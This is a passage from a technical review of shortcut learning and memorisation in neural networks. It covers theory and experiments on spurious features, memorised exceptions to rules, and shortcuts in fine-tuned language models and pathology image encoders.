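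When the core feature is noisy, the best possible classifier can also rely on a spurious feature to some extent. Hermann and colleagues therefore define shortcut bias as a model's reliance on the shortcut minus that of the best possible classifier. In their experiments, the core feature predicted 90% of labels. ReLU networks preferred the more available feature when both were equally predictive, and when that feature was amplified enough, they preferred it even if it was less predictive. The bias was larger in deeper networks.

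Linear models showed little bias, whereas in the earlier result, enlarging a spurious feature increased a linear classifier's reliance on it. Differences in the data probably explain this. Here the classes overlap and the 3,200 inputs vary along only two directions, so a single linear solution minimises the loss, and enlarging a feature only shrinks its weight. In the linear example of Puli and colleagues, noise features allow many solutions to fit the data, and the choice among them depends on scale.

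Hermann and colleagues use an approximate kernel to derive the rule that a ReLU network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger aᵢμᵢ, where aᵢ is the amplification of feature i and μᵢ is the distance of its class means from zero in standard deviations. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to μ = 1.28 and one of 75% to μ = 0.67, so the 75% feature dominates if its amplification is twice that of the 90% feature. The derivation assumes little variation within each class, and the difference between the features appears only in a ninth derivative, so the rule is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

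Availability also matters in images. When a circle and a square each indicated the label by their colour, a residual network preferred the larger shape even when it was less predictive. On Waterbirds, enlarging the birds, removing patches of the background and removing the background's colour each raised accuracy on birds shown against the "wrong" background.

### A linear shortcut against an XOR rule

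LaBonte and Muthukumar follow a network through training on a task with a simple spurious feature and a more complex core rule. Each input is a string of d entries, each +1 or −1. The core rule is "exclusive or" (XOR), so the label is +1 if the first two entries differ and −1 if they match. Neither entry alone helps predict the label. The third entry is the spurious feature, which agrees with the label except in a minority share q of the examples. The remaining entries are random.

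The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and SGD trains both layers on the logistic loss from small initial weights of size θ. Every step uses new examples, so the network cannot fit the minority examples by memorising them.

Early in training, up to constants and logarithmic factors, one step changes a unit's weights by

spurious part: η × (size of the spurious part + θ)

XOR part: η × (size of the XOR part + θ/√d)

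Both parts compound at similar rates, but the spurious part has a head start of about √d. The third entry correlates with the label by itself, while a unit can improve at XOR only if it already responds to the right combination of the first two entries. Training then passes through three phases:

- In a very short opening phase, each unit's output weight and its weight on the spurious entry take the same sign.
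- The spurious part then grows exponentially for about log(log d)/η steps, after which the network's answer on nearly every input is simply the third entry.
- For the rest of the run, majority examples have a margin of about γ and minority examples one of about −γ. The spurious part grows more slowly as γ rises, while the growth of the XOR part shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−γ).

The last phase is gradient starvation in a network that learns its own features. Examples that the shortcut already classifies correctly contribute little to learning XOR, and the minority examples are too rare to make up for this.

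The main theorem assumes small initial weights, large batches and a very strong correlation, with q much smaller than 1/log d, so that the minority share vanishes as the inputs get longer. After about log(d)/η steps, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority. A network of this kind would learn XOR in about the same number of steps if the third entry carried no information. The theorem does not rule out later recovery on the minority.

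With a weaker correlation, recovery seems possible. The spurious part stops growing when the minority's errors balance the majority's remaining gradient, at a margin of

γ* = ln((1 − q)/q)

The suppression of XOR then stops getting worse. In a simplified model of one unit, LaBonte and Muthukumar calculate when the XOR part catches up. If it starts at size w₀ while the spurious part is at its equilibrium, the time (steps multiplied by the learning rate) is

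ln(√γ*/w₀)/(2q(1 − q)γ*)

With w₀ = 0.01, this gives:

| Minority share q | Equilibrium margin γ* | Growth rate of the XOR part | Time until it catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.10 | 0.41 | 11 |
| 10% | 2.20 | 0.40 | 13 |
| 5% | 2.94 | 0.28 | 18 |
| 1% | 4.60 | 0.091 | 59 |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 0.014 | 404 |

In this simplified model, a strong correlation delays learning of the core rule but never prevents it. Simulations with 100 entries show the same result when the minority is large enough. Several units learned XOR after about 500 steps, and the network eventually classified both groups perfectly. Different units represented the two features, and the spurious part remained after the network had learned XOR.

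Earlier experiments had found the same pattern. In *Complexity Matters* (2024), Qiu, Kuang and Goel report that simpler or more strongly correlated spurious features slowed the learning of core features. They also found that separate subnetworks learned the core and spurious features, and that the networks retained the spurious features. Using a similar Boolean dataset, Vasudeva and colleagues found that networks trained with SGD relied heavily on the simple spurious feature, while those trained with Adam made more use of the core features.

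A preference for small weights cannot explain the early failure on the XOR task, because the max-margin network for this task computes XOR with four units and ignores the third entry.

### Batch size and an evolutionary game

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, argue that randomness in training affects which feature the network ends up using. In their model, each training example pushes the update towards either a core subnetwork or a shortcut subnetwork, and its payoff is the resulting drop in its own loss. If the network learns the shortcut first, there can be two stable states, one where all examples push towards the core subnetwork and one where all push towards the shortcut. Each example's payoff is higher in the first state, but when examples are evenly split, pushing towards the shortcut has the higher payoff.

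They conclude that full-batch gradient descent settles in the shortcut state, while the random fluctuations of mini-batch SGD lead to the core state. This does not contradict the XOR theorem, which requires batches so large that these fluctuations are negligible. But the game model assumes squared loss and two separate subnetworks that already exist, so it cannot explain how the subnetworks form.

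In experiments with coloured digits, networks learned the colour before the digit, and smaller batches reduced shortcut bias. The minimum-norm account of linear classifiers does not predict this effect of batch size, because SGD approaches the same max-margin solution at any batch size.

Adding random noise to the images increased the bias. Li and colleagues prove that a direction of strength β in the similarity matrix is lost in noise of level σ unless β exceeds σ. Above that threshold, the squared overlap between the true direction and the one recovered from the data is 1 − σ²/β². With σ = 1, this overlap is 0.89 for a shortcut of strength 3 and 0.31 for a core feature of strength 1.2. With σ = 1.5, the shortcut's overlap is still 0.75, but the core feature is lost. The minimum-norm account also predicts more reliance on the shortcut when noise obscures the core feature, so the increase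 in bias does not favour either explanation.

### Testing the explanations against one another

In a kernel model with squared loss, features rank the same by learning order as by norm. The error along each independent direction of the kernel shrinks at a rate equal to that direction's eigenvalue, and the squared norm needed to fit the direction is inversely proportional to the same eigenvalue. In the earlier example with a 95% majority, the eigenvalues at the cluster centres were 1.9 and 0.1. The model therefore learns the majority direction 19 times as fast as the minority direction, and fitting it adds one nineteenth as much to the squared norm. So if a network learns the shortcut first, that is not evidence against the minimum-norm account.

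Other experiments can separate the explanations. The table lists the predictions that follow from each explanation, although few of the papers state all of them.

| Change | Minimum norm | Simplicity bias | Gradient starvation | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train for longer | Reliance persists if the shortcut lowers the norm | Reliance persists | Reliance falls if some examples still have large errors | No clear prediction |
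| Enlarge the spurious feature, same correlation | More reliance, if many solutions fit | No change | More reliance | More reliance |
| Prevent memorisation | Usually less reliance | No change | Less reliance in the long run | No clear prediction |
| Replace logistic with squared loss | Reliance can persist | No change | Less reliance | No clear prediction |

**Training time.** In the linear example of Puli and colleagues, the classifier still did worse than chance after 50,000 passes through the data, with a training loss of around 10⁻⁹. It had fitted its minority examples through noise, so they no longer produced errors that could correct it. In the XOR simulations and the coloured-digit experiment of Li and colleagues, the core feature became stronger later in training. The XOR network could not fit its minority examples through noise. Bayat and colleagues saw both outcomes in the simulation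 described earlier, where the model shifted to the core feature only when example-specific noise was absent. Longer training therefore seems to help as long as the minority examples remain unfitted, which supports starvation and the minimum-norm account over a fixed preference for simple rules.

**Feature scale.** In Hermann and colleagues' image experiments, enlarging a spurious feature while keeping its correlation fixed increased reliance on it. This counts against defining simplicity only by the number of linear pieces, but the other three accounts all predict it. The linear models with overlapping classes are more informative, because a larger feature is still learned faster but gains no advantage in the final solution. The minimum-norm account predicts this lack of advantage when only one solution minimises the loss.

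Lim and colleagues point out that a larger feature is learned faster but can end up with a smaller weight. It can still contribute more to the output. In their formula for squared loss, if the centre of a cluster with 10% of the data and a variance of 0.1 moves from distance 1 to distance 2, the model learns that direction 2.5 times as fast. The weight drops from 0.5 to 0.4, but the output at the centre rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

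The XOR network relied on the shortcut without being able to memorise anything, so a shortcut can form without memorisation. Geometric skew does not require memorisation either, since photographs with a partly hidden bird were enough. But in the XOR simulations, the core rule recovered when the minority was large enough. Memorisation can make a temporary shortcut permanent, because it removes the training errors that would otherwise lead the network to the core feature. Shah and colleagues trained networks that memorised exceptions to a 95% rule, which fits this explanation, but they did not test whether the same networks would have learned the bands from a stream of new examples.

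The evidence on the role of the loss function is mixed. In the context-dependent task CD-3, described earlier, using squared loss instead of the max-margin solution on the same representation turned wrong answers into correct ones. But the shortcut that Lim and colleagues derived for linear models under squared loss also appeared when they trained a small ReLU network on widely scattered clusters of points. So starvation under the logistic loss can be only part of the explanation.

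## When memorising exceptions leaves the rule intact

Memorisation can make a shortcut permanent, but a model that memorised nothing would get many rare cases wrong. Some training examples have no close match in the data, and others are true exceptions to a rule. Whether fitting these examples damages the rule depends on what else changes in the readout.

### Rare cases that a model has to memorise

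Feldman argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that high accuracy on realistic data requires memorisation. A class such as "bird" consists of many subpopulations, for instance one species seen from one angle. Most of them are rare, and many appear exactly once in the training set. If the model cannot infer the label of such an example from the rest of the data, it has to memorise that label.

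In a training set of n examples, memorising a singleton, the only example from its subpopulation, is useful if that subpopulation makes up about 1/n of all data, because more members will probably appear later. It is useless if the subpopulation is far rarer, but a learner cannot tell the two cases apart from one example. Suppose half of all data come from n/2 subpopulations with a frequency of 1/n each, and the other half from n²/2 subpopulations with a frequency of 1/n² each. About 27% of the singletons then belong to the more frequent kind. A learner that ignores all singletons to avoid memorising the useless ones also misses these useful ones.

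When the labels are correct, Feldman's main theorem puts a price on this:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + p₁ × (number of singletons the model gets wrong)

Here p₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that appeared once in the training data. With 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations, where the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i, p₁ is about 0.47/n. About 17% of the examples are singletons, meaning each is the only example from its subpopulation. With ten classes, a learner that fits the singletons poorly has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the optimum of 15%.

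The argument requires the prediction on a training example to carry over to the rest of its subpopulation. Feldman's behavioural definition of memorisation allows this, but memorising through a feature that responds to only one photograph would not carry the prediction over. Feldman also notes that memorising a wrong label is unnecessary, and can be harmful, when the subpopulation has many other examples.

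Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the argument by training thousands of networks on random 70% subsets of standard image datasets. About 32% of ImageNet examples had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random.

"What Neural Networks Memorize and Why" reports 1,015 pairs in CIFAR-100 in which a memorised training image noticeably improved accuracy on one test image. Of the 888 test images involved, 774 appeared in only one pair. Removing the training images in these pairs lowered accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52% overall, and from 72.14% to 45.38% on the affected test images. The strongest pairs were mostly near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, so part of the benefit comes from how the dataset was collected. The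 remaining pairs, more than 80% of the total, mostly showed similar but separate scenes.

One of their experiments limits how much any account of readout weights can explain. They trained a network on all of CIFAR-100, froze its representation and retrained only the readout on subsets of the data. Then 38 training images had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. The frozen representation already placed unusual images close to others of their class, so the readout no longer needed to memorise them.

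### A ranking with one exception

Cheng and Lippl study a task in which a model must learn a rule and an exception to it together. Nine teams, A to I, form a ranking, and the model trains on the eight neighbouring pairs (A beats B, B beats C, and so on to H beats I). It also learns that F beats D, which contradicts the ranking and creates a loop in which D beats E, E beats F and F beats D.

The model should memorise the loop and still apply the ranking elsewhere. It should infer that A beats C, a pair that comes before the loop, and that C beats G, a pair that spans it. Whether the second inference is right depends on the subject matter. Cheng and Lippl checked starting hands in Texas Hold'em poker, where such loops occur, and found that both kinds of inference were usually correct.

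Their model is ridge regression on a fixed representation with the similarity pattern of the three-object task. They describe the representation by its conjunctivity factor, α = 1 − 2S(1;2), which is the salience of the conjunction. With similarities scaled as before and a ridge penalty of τ, their theorem gives each team j a rank rⱼ such that

output for a new pair = rⱼ − rₖ

output for a training pair = m × (label) + (1 − m) × (rⱼ − rₖ), where m = α/(α + τ)

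The conjunction features supply the difference between the two formulas, so every inference about a new pair depends on the ranks alone. Cheng and Lippl derive a closed formula for the ranks. An equivalent description is that the ranks minimise

sum over training pairs of (1 − (winner's rank − loser's rank))² + ρ × (sum of squared ranks)

with ρ = 2(α + τ)/(1 − α). A more conjunctive representation and a larger penalty both raise ρ, so they distort the ranking in the same way. The table gives the ranks without a penalty:

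| α | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| 0.15 | 1.15 | 0.55 | 0.15 | −0.19 | 0 | 0.19 | −0.15 | −0.55 | −1.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.09 | −0.02 | −0.17 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.02 | −0.09 | −0.36 |

At α = 0 the representation is fully additive and the model can only rank the items. No ranking satisfies a loop, so the best fit gives D, E and F the same rank. Every inference outside the loop is correct, but the outputs for the three loop pairs are zero. At α = 1 the model learns all nine training pairs, but all ranks are zero, so it cannot infer any untrained pair.

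In between, the ranking runs backwards inside the loop, with F above D, because small ranks need only small weights. Moving A, B and C down together, and G, H and I up together, brings all six closer to zero without changing the differences within either section. D has to stay below C, so it moves down too, and F moves up with G. At α = 0.15, the ranking then contributes −0.19 to the output for "D beats E", and the conjunction feature supplies the remaining 1.19. For the exception, "F beats D", the ranking contributes 0.39 and the conjunction feature only 0.61. The model therefore memorises the exception less than the two ordinary pairs beside it.

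### When a model manages both

The same movement brings C and G closer together and can reverse their order. For this task, the formula for the ranks puts C above G only if

3α + 2τ < 1

Without a penalty, the salience S of each team must therefore exceed 1/3. By the values given earlier, random ReLU networks with up to three hidden layers meet this condition, though the three-layer network barely does, and one with eight layers does not. An additive model can't learn the loop, so without a penalty the model succeeds at both tasks when α is between 0 and 1/3.

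| α | Penalty τ | "C beats G" (new) | "D beats E" (training) | "F beats D" (training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | close to 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.20 | −0.09 | 0.46 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.15 | 0.5 | −0.04 | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.04 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The ridge penalty, which is meant to discourage memorisation, leads to errors here. At α = 0.15, which is typical of one hidden layer of ReLU units, a penalty above 0.275 reverses C and G while the model still classifies every training pair correctly. The penalty distorts the order of the ranks by shrinking them. The second row shows the opposite failure with a nearly additive representation, where the inference is still correct but the model gets an ordinary training pair wrong. Cheng and Lippl conclude that almost additive representations can memorise exceptions harmlessly, but only without explicit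 regularisation.

Inferences within a section, such as "A beats C", are correct for every α between 0 and 1. Inferences across the middle would also be correct for every such α without the exception. At α = 0.15, the exception reduces the output for "C beats G" from 0.70 to 0.30, even though neither team is part of the exception.

Longer sections make the inference across the loop harder. With four teams in each section instead of three, the limit on α without a penalty falls from 0.33 to 0.17, because the ranks at the ends are larger and pull harder towards zero. Lengthening the loop from three teams to five lowers it only to 0.31. Cheng and Lippl found the same difference across their wider set of calculations.

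### The same task in language models

Cheng and Lippl then finetuned four pretrained language models on such rankings: Llama 3.2 (1 and 3 billion parameters) and Qwen 3.5 (2 and 4 billion). Each training example paired a question about whether one side would beat another with the answer "Yes" or "No". The sides were invented sports teams, real baseball teams, or poker hands ranked in their true or reversed order. The researchers drew 100 random rankings for each kind of team and 50 for each kind of poker task.

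The experiments compared three finetuning methods. Full finetuning changed all the weights and was used only on the smaller model in each family. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) changed the weights through small added matrices. The third method trained only the readout, with a penalty on its distance from the pretrained weights.

Without an exception, the models generally inferred the ranking with accuracy above chance, although LoRA did worse than the other methods. With the exception, accuracy generally stayed above chance for inferences within a section. For inferences across the loop, accuracy varied between models and sometimes fell below 50%, so those models had learned a wrong order. In all models and tasks, accuracy was lower on the training pairs "D beats E" and "E beats F" than on "F beats D", as the backward ranking predicts.

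When the researchers trained only the readout, stronger penalties eventually pushed accuracy on "C beats G" below chance, while accuracy on "A beats C" fell but never dropped below chance. In the fully finetuned models, longer sections reduced performance more than a longer loop did. The readout results are the least surprising, because training only the readout is close to the ridge regression in the theory. The full finetuning results are stronger evidence, because the representation could change. The theory did not account for the LoRA results, where lowering the rank of the added matrices often improved accuracy on the loop.

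### Arbitrary facts alongside a rule

A single exception in the middle of a ranking affects particular neighbours. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, consider many exceptions with no pattern. Each input is a vector of d random numbers. A fraction 1 − ε of the examples have labels that follow a linear rule, and the rest are "facts" with random labels. The learner does not know which examples are facts.

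The training data are the same as for a rule with label noise, but the model is scored both on applying the rule to new inputs and on returning the random label of every fact. A linear classifier cannot do both well, since the weights that express the rule carry no information about the facts. Kernel models can, and in high dimensions only two properties of the kernel matter: the strength L of its linear part, which learns the rule, and the strength N of its nonlinear part, which stores facts.

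For kernel ridge regression (squared loss), N acts on new inputs like an extra ridge penalty, as in the random-features results of Bombari and Mondelli. With an explicit penalty of λ, the error on the rule is lowest when

(N + λ)/L = π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1

If N alone makes up this total, the best penalty is zero, and the model stores every fact without learning the rule any less well. If N is smaller, the best model needs an explicit penalty and forgets some facts. If N is larger, the model stores all the facts but learns the rule less well than it could. When 10% of the examples are facts, the ideal ratio N/L is 0.94. The next table applies the equations of Farné and colleagues to about 2.2 examples per dimension, with no explicit penalty, so every model recalls all its facts.

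| Kernel (random units) | N/L | Error on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Error function (a smooth step) | 0.09 | 22.1% |
| ReLU | 0.36 | 21.2% |
| Sign | 0.57 | 21.0% |
| Ideal ratio | 0.94 | 20.8% |

No method could get an error below 20.1%, so most of the remaining error comes from the shortage of data. Even the least suitable kernel in the table loses only 1.3 percentage points by storing everything.

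Support vector machines behave similarly, but no kernel gives them both perfect recall and the lowest error on the rule. In the same setting, a ReLU kernel with a tuned penalty reached 20.3% error on the rule but failed to recall some facts. The ratio of kernel error to the best possible error grows with more data. For ridge regression, the error falls as the inverse square root of the number of examples per dimension, whatever the kernel, while the best possible error falls as the inverse of that number. Numerical results suggest the same slower rate for support vector machines. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any neural network can combine the faster rate with perfect recall.

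They also built an image version from CIFAR-10, in which cats and dogs followed the rule and photographs of cars had random labels. With a fixed kernel, the most accurate setting did not achieve full recall. They then trained convolutional networks on 6,144 images, including 1,228 cars, froze the representations and refitted the readout with various penalties. With random features or a trained two-layer network, the readout that was most accurate on new cats and dogs failed to reproduce some of the car labels. With a trained four-layer network, the best readout reproduced all the car labels and was also more accurate on the animals.

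The original training had already used the random labels, so the four-layer representation may have separated the cars before the readout was refitted, as in Feldman and Zhang's readout experiment. The test was also favourable, because new cats and dogs share little with cars.

### Rare features in new combinations

Memorised details can also help on inputs that, as a whole, resemble no training example. *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) proves this for the minimum-norm solution of a linear model. Each input combines a few features from a large set in which some are common and most are very rare. The target is a weighted sum of the features present.

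Most training examples contain at most one rare feature. The common features appear often enough in the examples without rare features for the model to recover their weights exactly. If another example has a target of 9 and contains one rare feature and two common features with weights 2 and 3, the rare feature's weight must be 4. The model can therefore learn this weight from one example, and the weight stays correct when the feature later appears beside another rare feature. With label noise of variance σ², each rare feature seen once adds an error of about σ², up to a logarithmic factor.

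The proof assumes that feature frequencies fall off quickly. When they fall off more slowly, more examples contain several rare features. A single target then does not determine how to divide the remainder among those features, and the minimum-norm solution spreads it over all of them. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, errors rose in this case.

They also trained image networks to add up three handwritten digits. Ten characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwriting from many alphabets, each appeared in only one training example, with an arbitrary value from 0 to 9. Each test input contained two of the same ten images, which had never appeared together in training.

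| Network | Test loss, no weight penalty | Test loss, strong weight penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Processes each image separately, adds the outputs | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Processes each separately, linear layer on top | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Processes each separately, two layers on top | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Processes all three images together | 22.97 | 23.65 |

The penalty raised the average training loss only to between 0.02 and 0.05, but errors on ten examples barely change an average over about 32,000. The last network also fitted its training data almost perfectly without the penalty, yet it failed the test. It could fit each training example using features of the whole triple (the conjunction feature of the earlier tasks), while the other networks had to attach a value to the character itself.

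### How an exception affects new inputs

A feature that responds to only one training example contributes nothing to the output for any other input, so memorising can damage a rule only through the weights on features that new inputs share. In Waterbirds, fitting the minority photographs individually lets the background keep a weight it would otherwise lose. In the ranking task, the exception shifts the ranks of C and G. The networks that learned the Omniglot characters also put weight on features that recur in the test, but those weights were correct.

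Memorising random exceptions does little damage to the rule because the exceptions don't push the readout weights in a common direction. Suppose annotators cannot identify the bird in 10% of photographs, and bird and background are unrelated in the data. If they guess at random, the wrong labels favour neither background. With plenty of data and enough example-specific features to fit every label, the minimum-norm readout gives the bird a weight of 0.9 and the background a weight of zero. If they guess from the background instead, the same number of labels is wrong and the bird's weight is still 0.9, but the background's weight rises to 0.1.

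Both models fit all their training labels and correctly classify a clearly visible waterbird on land, with margins of 0.9 and 0.8. The second model misclassifies the bird once branches reduce the bird feature below 0.11. If annotators guessed from the background in half of the photographs, the two weights would be equal and the margin on every waterbird on land would be zero. Zhou and colleagues similarly warn that memorising rare features can hurt when they are mislabelled or spuriously correlated with the label or with other features.

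## Shortcuts in pretrained vision and language models

Developers now pretrain most image and language models on broad data and then adapt them to a narrower task. Studies from 2025 and 2026 still found shortcuts in models that match images with text, medical image models, language models and the reward models that help to train chatbots. Most of these studies measure how much a model relies on a cue. They don't measure the norm of its weights or check which training examples it memorised, so they give better evidence that a shortcut exists than of what caused it.

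### How pretraining changes the conditions

The minimum-norm argument describes training that ends in an exact fit. Pretraining on a very large dataset rarely reaches one, because the model sees each example only a few times and its loss stays well above zero. Examples that contradict a shortcut therefore keep producing errors that can correct it, as in the XOR simulations. In fine-tuning, an exact fit is often easy to reach, because a model with over 100 million weights may learn a task from a few dozen examples.

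Pretraining can also supply clearer core features, which greatly reduce the worst-group error in the linear model of Sagawa and colleagues.

Fine-tuning also starts from the pretrained weights. If it changes them only slightly, it favours the smallest change that fits the new data, however large the pretrained weights are. The final output is then the pretrained output plus a correction, which only has to fit the pretrained model's errors.

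The task with the green circle shows how much this can matter. With a salience of 0.4 and no pretraining, the margin on the green circle was 0.471. Suppose the pretrained model already outputs q for green objects and −q for purple ones. The correction then has to fit only 1 − q times each label, and the margin becomes

q + 0.471(1 − q)

With q = 0.6 this is 0.79. If the pretrained output follows shape instead, with q for diamonds and −q for circles, the margin is

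0.471(1 + q) − q

With q = 0.6 this is 0.15, and it is negative when q exceeds 0.89. Both models fit the three training examples exactly, so the difference does not show up in their training accuracy.

Pretraining also affects how much each feature adds to the norm. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, analyse diagonal linear networks, in which the overall weight on each input feature is a product of a first-layer and a second-layer weight. After pretraining, they reset the second layer to a fixed size γ and fine-tune both layers until the network fits its data. Depending on the scale of the initial weights, fine-tuning can minimise any of these:

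- the sum of β²/|β_pre|, where β is a feature's new weight and β_pre its pretrained weight
- the plain sum of squares, so that pretraining has no influence
- the sum of absolute weights, which favours a few features and also ignores pretraining
- an intermediate measure that favours a few features and, to some extent, those that were strong in pretraining

Their general formula also gives the share of the output that comes from a core feature and from a spurious one. Suppose the bird and background features have equal values on every fine-tuning photograph, but the background had four times the bird's weight after pretraining. With tiny initial weights and γ = 0, the background supplies 80% of the output. If the bird instead had four times the background's weight, the background would supply 20%. With a very large γ, each feature supplies 50% in both cases.

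This application to shortcuts is deduced from the formula. In their image experiments, Anguita and colleagues tested ordinary generalisation, using a residual network pretrained on 98 classes of CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned on the other two. Starting with smaller weights in the early layers helped, as expected from the theory.

### Kernel descriptions of fine-tuning

These calculations are most useful if fine-tuning behaves like a kernel model. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested this in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* on RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million weights. They used the neural tangent kernel, which represents each input by the gradient of the model's output with respect to every weight.

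The kernel description of fine-tuning requires that the change in the output be close to the gradient times the change in the weights, and that the gradients stay roughly the same. Malladi and colleagues counted the first condition as met if the linear approximation recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning. They counted the second as met if the average relative change in the kernel's entries was below 2, which is a lenient threshold. They also required the kernel model to reach 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance.

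Eight of 14 language tasks met all three criteria consistently across random training sets of 16 or 64 examples per label. On film reviews, with 64 examples per label, fine-tuning reached 89.7% accuracy and the kernel 89.2%. The task was phrased as a blank to fill, such as "It was great" or "It was terrible" after a review. Without such a prompt, the kernel trailed fine-tuning by up to 16 percentage points on tasks where it had trailed by only 3 with one. The paper's theory suggests that the prompt matters because a pretrained model that can already almost solve the task has little to change.

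The kernel did worse on entailment, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. On two standard datasets, MNLI and SNLI, fine-tuning reached 68.7% and 77.3% accuracy, compared with 60.4% and 65.5% for the kernel. Word overlap is a familiar shortcut in such tasks, so the kernel description is weak where it would be particularly useful. Malladi and colleagues suspect that the gap comes from their prompts, which produced ungrammatical sentences for some of these examples.

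A penalty on the distance from the pretrained weights can bring fine-tuning closer to the kernel model. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) prove a bound on the gap between the two and test the penalty on RoBERTa-base with low-rank adaptation. On a test of grammatical acceptability, a penalty of 10 reduced the distance between the outputs of the network and its linear approximation from 1.47 to 1.12, with accuracy unchanged at about 80%. On film reviews, the same penalty reduced the distance from 2.79 to 2.30, but a weaker penalty of 0.1 increased it to 3.40, so the penalty's effect is less regular than the bound might suggest.

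For larger language models, *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that the kernel changes during fine-tuning but its main directions stay stable, which would mean that fine-tuning mostly strengthens or weakens existing features. None of these three papers tests a shortcut. The closest test is Cheng and Lippl's ranking task, where fine-tuned language models made several of the errors that kernel theory predicts.

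### Hospital signatures in pathology models

Some of the best-controlled evidence of shortcuts comes from medical imaging. Pathology foundation models are encoders pretrained on large numbers of microscope images of tissue. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, and the encoders pick up these differences along with the biology. If one hospital contributes most of the tumours to a training set, a classifier can use that hospital's staining as a shortcut.

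Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, compared 20 such encoders without changing their weights. On Camelyon, a benchmark of 20,400 image tiles, a simple nearest-neighbour classifier distinguished tumour from normal tissue with 93% to 99% accuracy and identified the hospital with 91% to 100% accuracy. Almost every encoder therefore contained information about both tissue type and hospital, and the question was which had more influence on the similarity between tiles.

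To measure this, Grisi and colleagues compared each tile's distance to the nearest tiles with the same biology from another hospital with its distance to the nearest tiles with different biology from the same hospital. Their margin is positive if the first distance is smaller. The median margin was positive for 13 encoders and negative for seven, and ranged from −0.44 to 0.20. Even the best encoder had a margin of zero or less on 13% of tiles. DINOv2-B, a model trained on ordinary photographs, had a higher median than 11 of the pathology encoders.

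The kernel model explains why this comparison matters. Suppose all training tumours come from hospital A and all normal tissue from hospital B. By symmetry, the two kinds of example have equal and opposite coefficients, a and −a. For a new tumour from hospital B, the output is

a × (similarity to tumours from A − similarity to normal tissue from B)

The answer is correct only if shared biology makes two tiles more similar than a shared hospital does. Grisi and colleagues found that encoders with higher median margins lost less accuracy to shortcuts when a linear readout was trained on their features. Since the encoder was fixed, the readout must have learned the shortcut from features already present after pretraining.

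The presence of a core feature does little to predict the outcome. Readouts from two encoders, CONCH and Hibou-L, both predicted the biology with 97% accuracy, but the median margin was 0.20 for CONCH and −0.44 for Hibou-L. *Beyond Decodability* draws a similar distinction for ordinary images, where networks trained from scratch often let a readout recover each property of an image but still fail on new combinations of properties.

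Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (*Do Center Biases Propagate?*, 2026) varied the number of counterexamples directly. They took slides from two hospitals in each of four cancer datasets and built training sets of constant size in which the correlation between diagnosis and hospital rose from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. When the classes and hospitals are equally represented, a correlation of 0.5 means that 75% of slides follow the pattern, and a correlation of 1 means that all of them do. Diagnosis and hospital were uncorrelated in the test slides, so a classifier that used only the hospital would score 50%.

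The researchers froze six encoders and trained a module that combined the patches of a slide and classified the result. Accuracy fell as the correlation increased, across encoders and datasets. The table gives the average accuracy over the whole range of correlations, using the simpler of two combining modules. It also gives the margins from Grisi and colleagues for the four encoders in both studies.

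| Encoder | Median margin, Camelyon tiles | Average accuracy, CAMELYON16 slides | Average accuracy, four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONCH | 0.20 | 79.1% | 85.0% |
| Virchow2 | 0.20 | 65.5% | 72.2% |
| H-optimus-1 | 0.08 | 56.2% | 67.7% |
| UNI2 | 0.04 | 63.6% | 71.9% |

CONCH comes first or joint first in every column, but Virchow2 has the same margin and does much worse on slides. The average reflects both ordinary accuracy and the loss from the shortcut, so the gap may not be due to the shortcut alone. Carretero and colleagues also don't report training accuracy, so we don't know how many exceptions the classifiers memorised at correlations below 1. At a correlation of 1 there were no exceptions to memorise.

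These tests include correlations stronger than hospitals are likely to produce. *Beyond Diagnostic Performance* (2025) found only a slight decline in accuracy in the setting it describes as most realistic, but heavy reliance on hospital cues when the correlation was extreme. Encoders are also improving. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (November 2026) reported that extra training raised every tested encoder's score on a standard robustness measure, to around 0.9, where 1 is best.

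Evidence from other kinds of medical image is harder to interpret. A chest drain, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, is a typical shortcut for recognising that condition on an X-ray. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) covered the clinically relevant parts of chest X-rays and found that networks trained on one large dataset still did better than chance. The uncovered parts must therefore have contained usable cues, but a network might rely on them less when the lungs are visible.

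*The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) tested GPT-5 on multiple-choice questions published by the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model scored 80.9% with the questions' images and 67.6% without them. Some of the text-only answers may have come from surface cues, and others from sound reasoning about the patient's history.

### Backgrounds in image-text models

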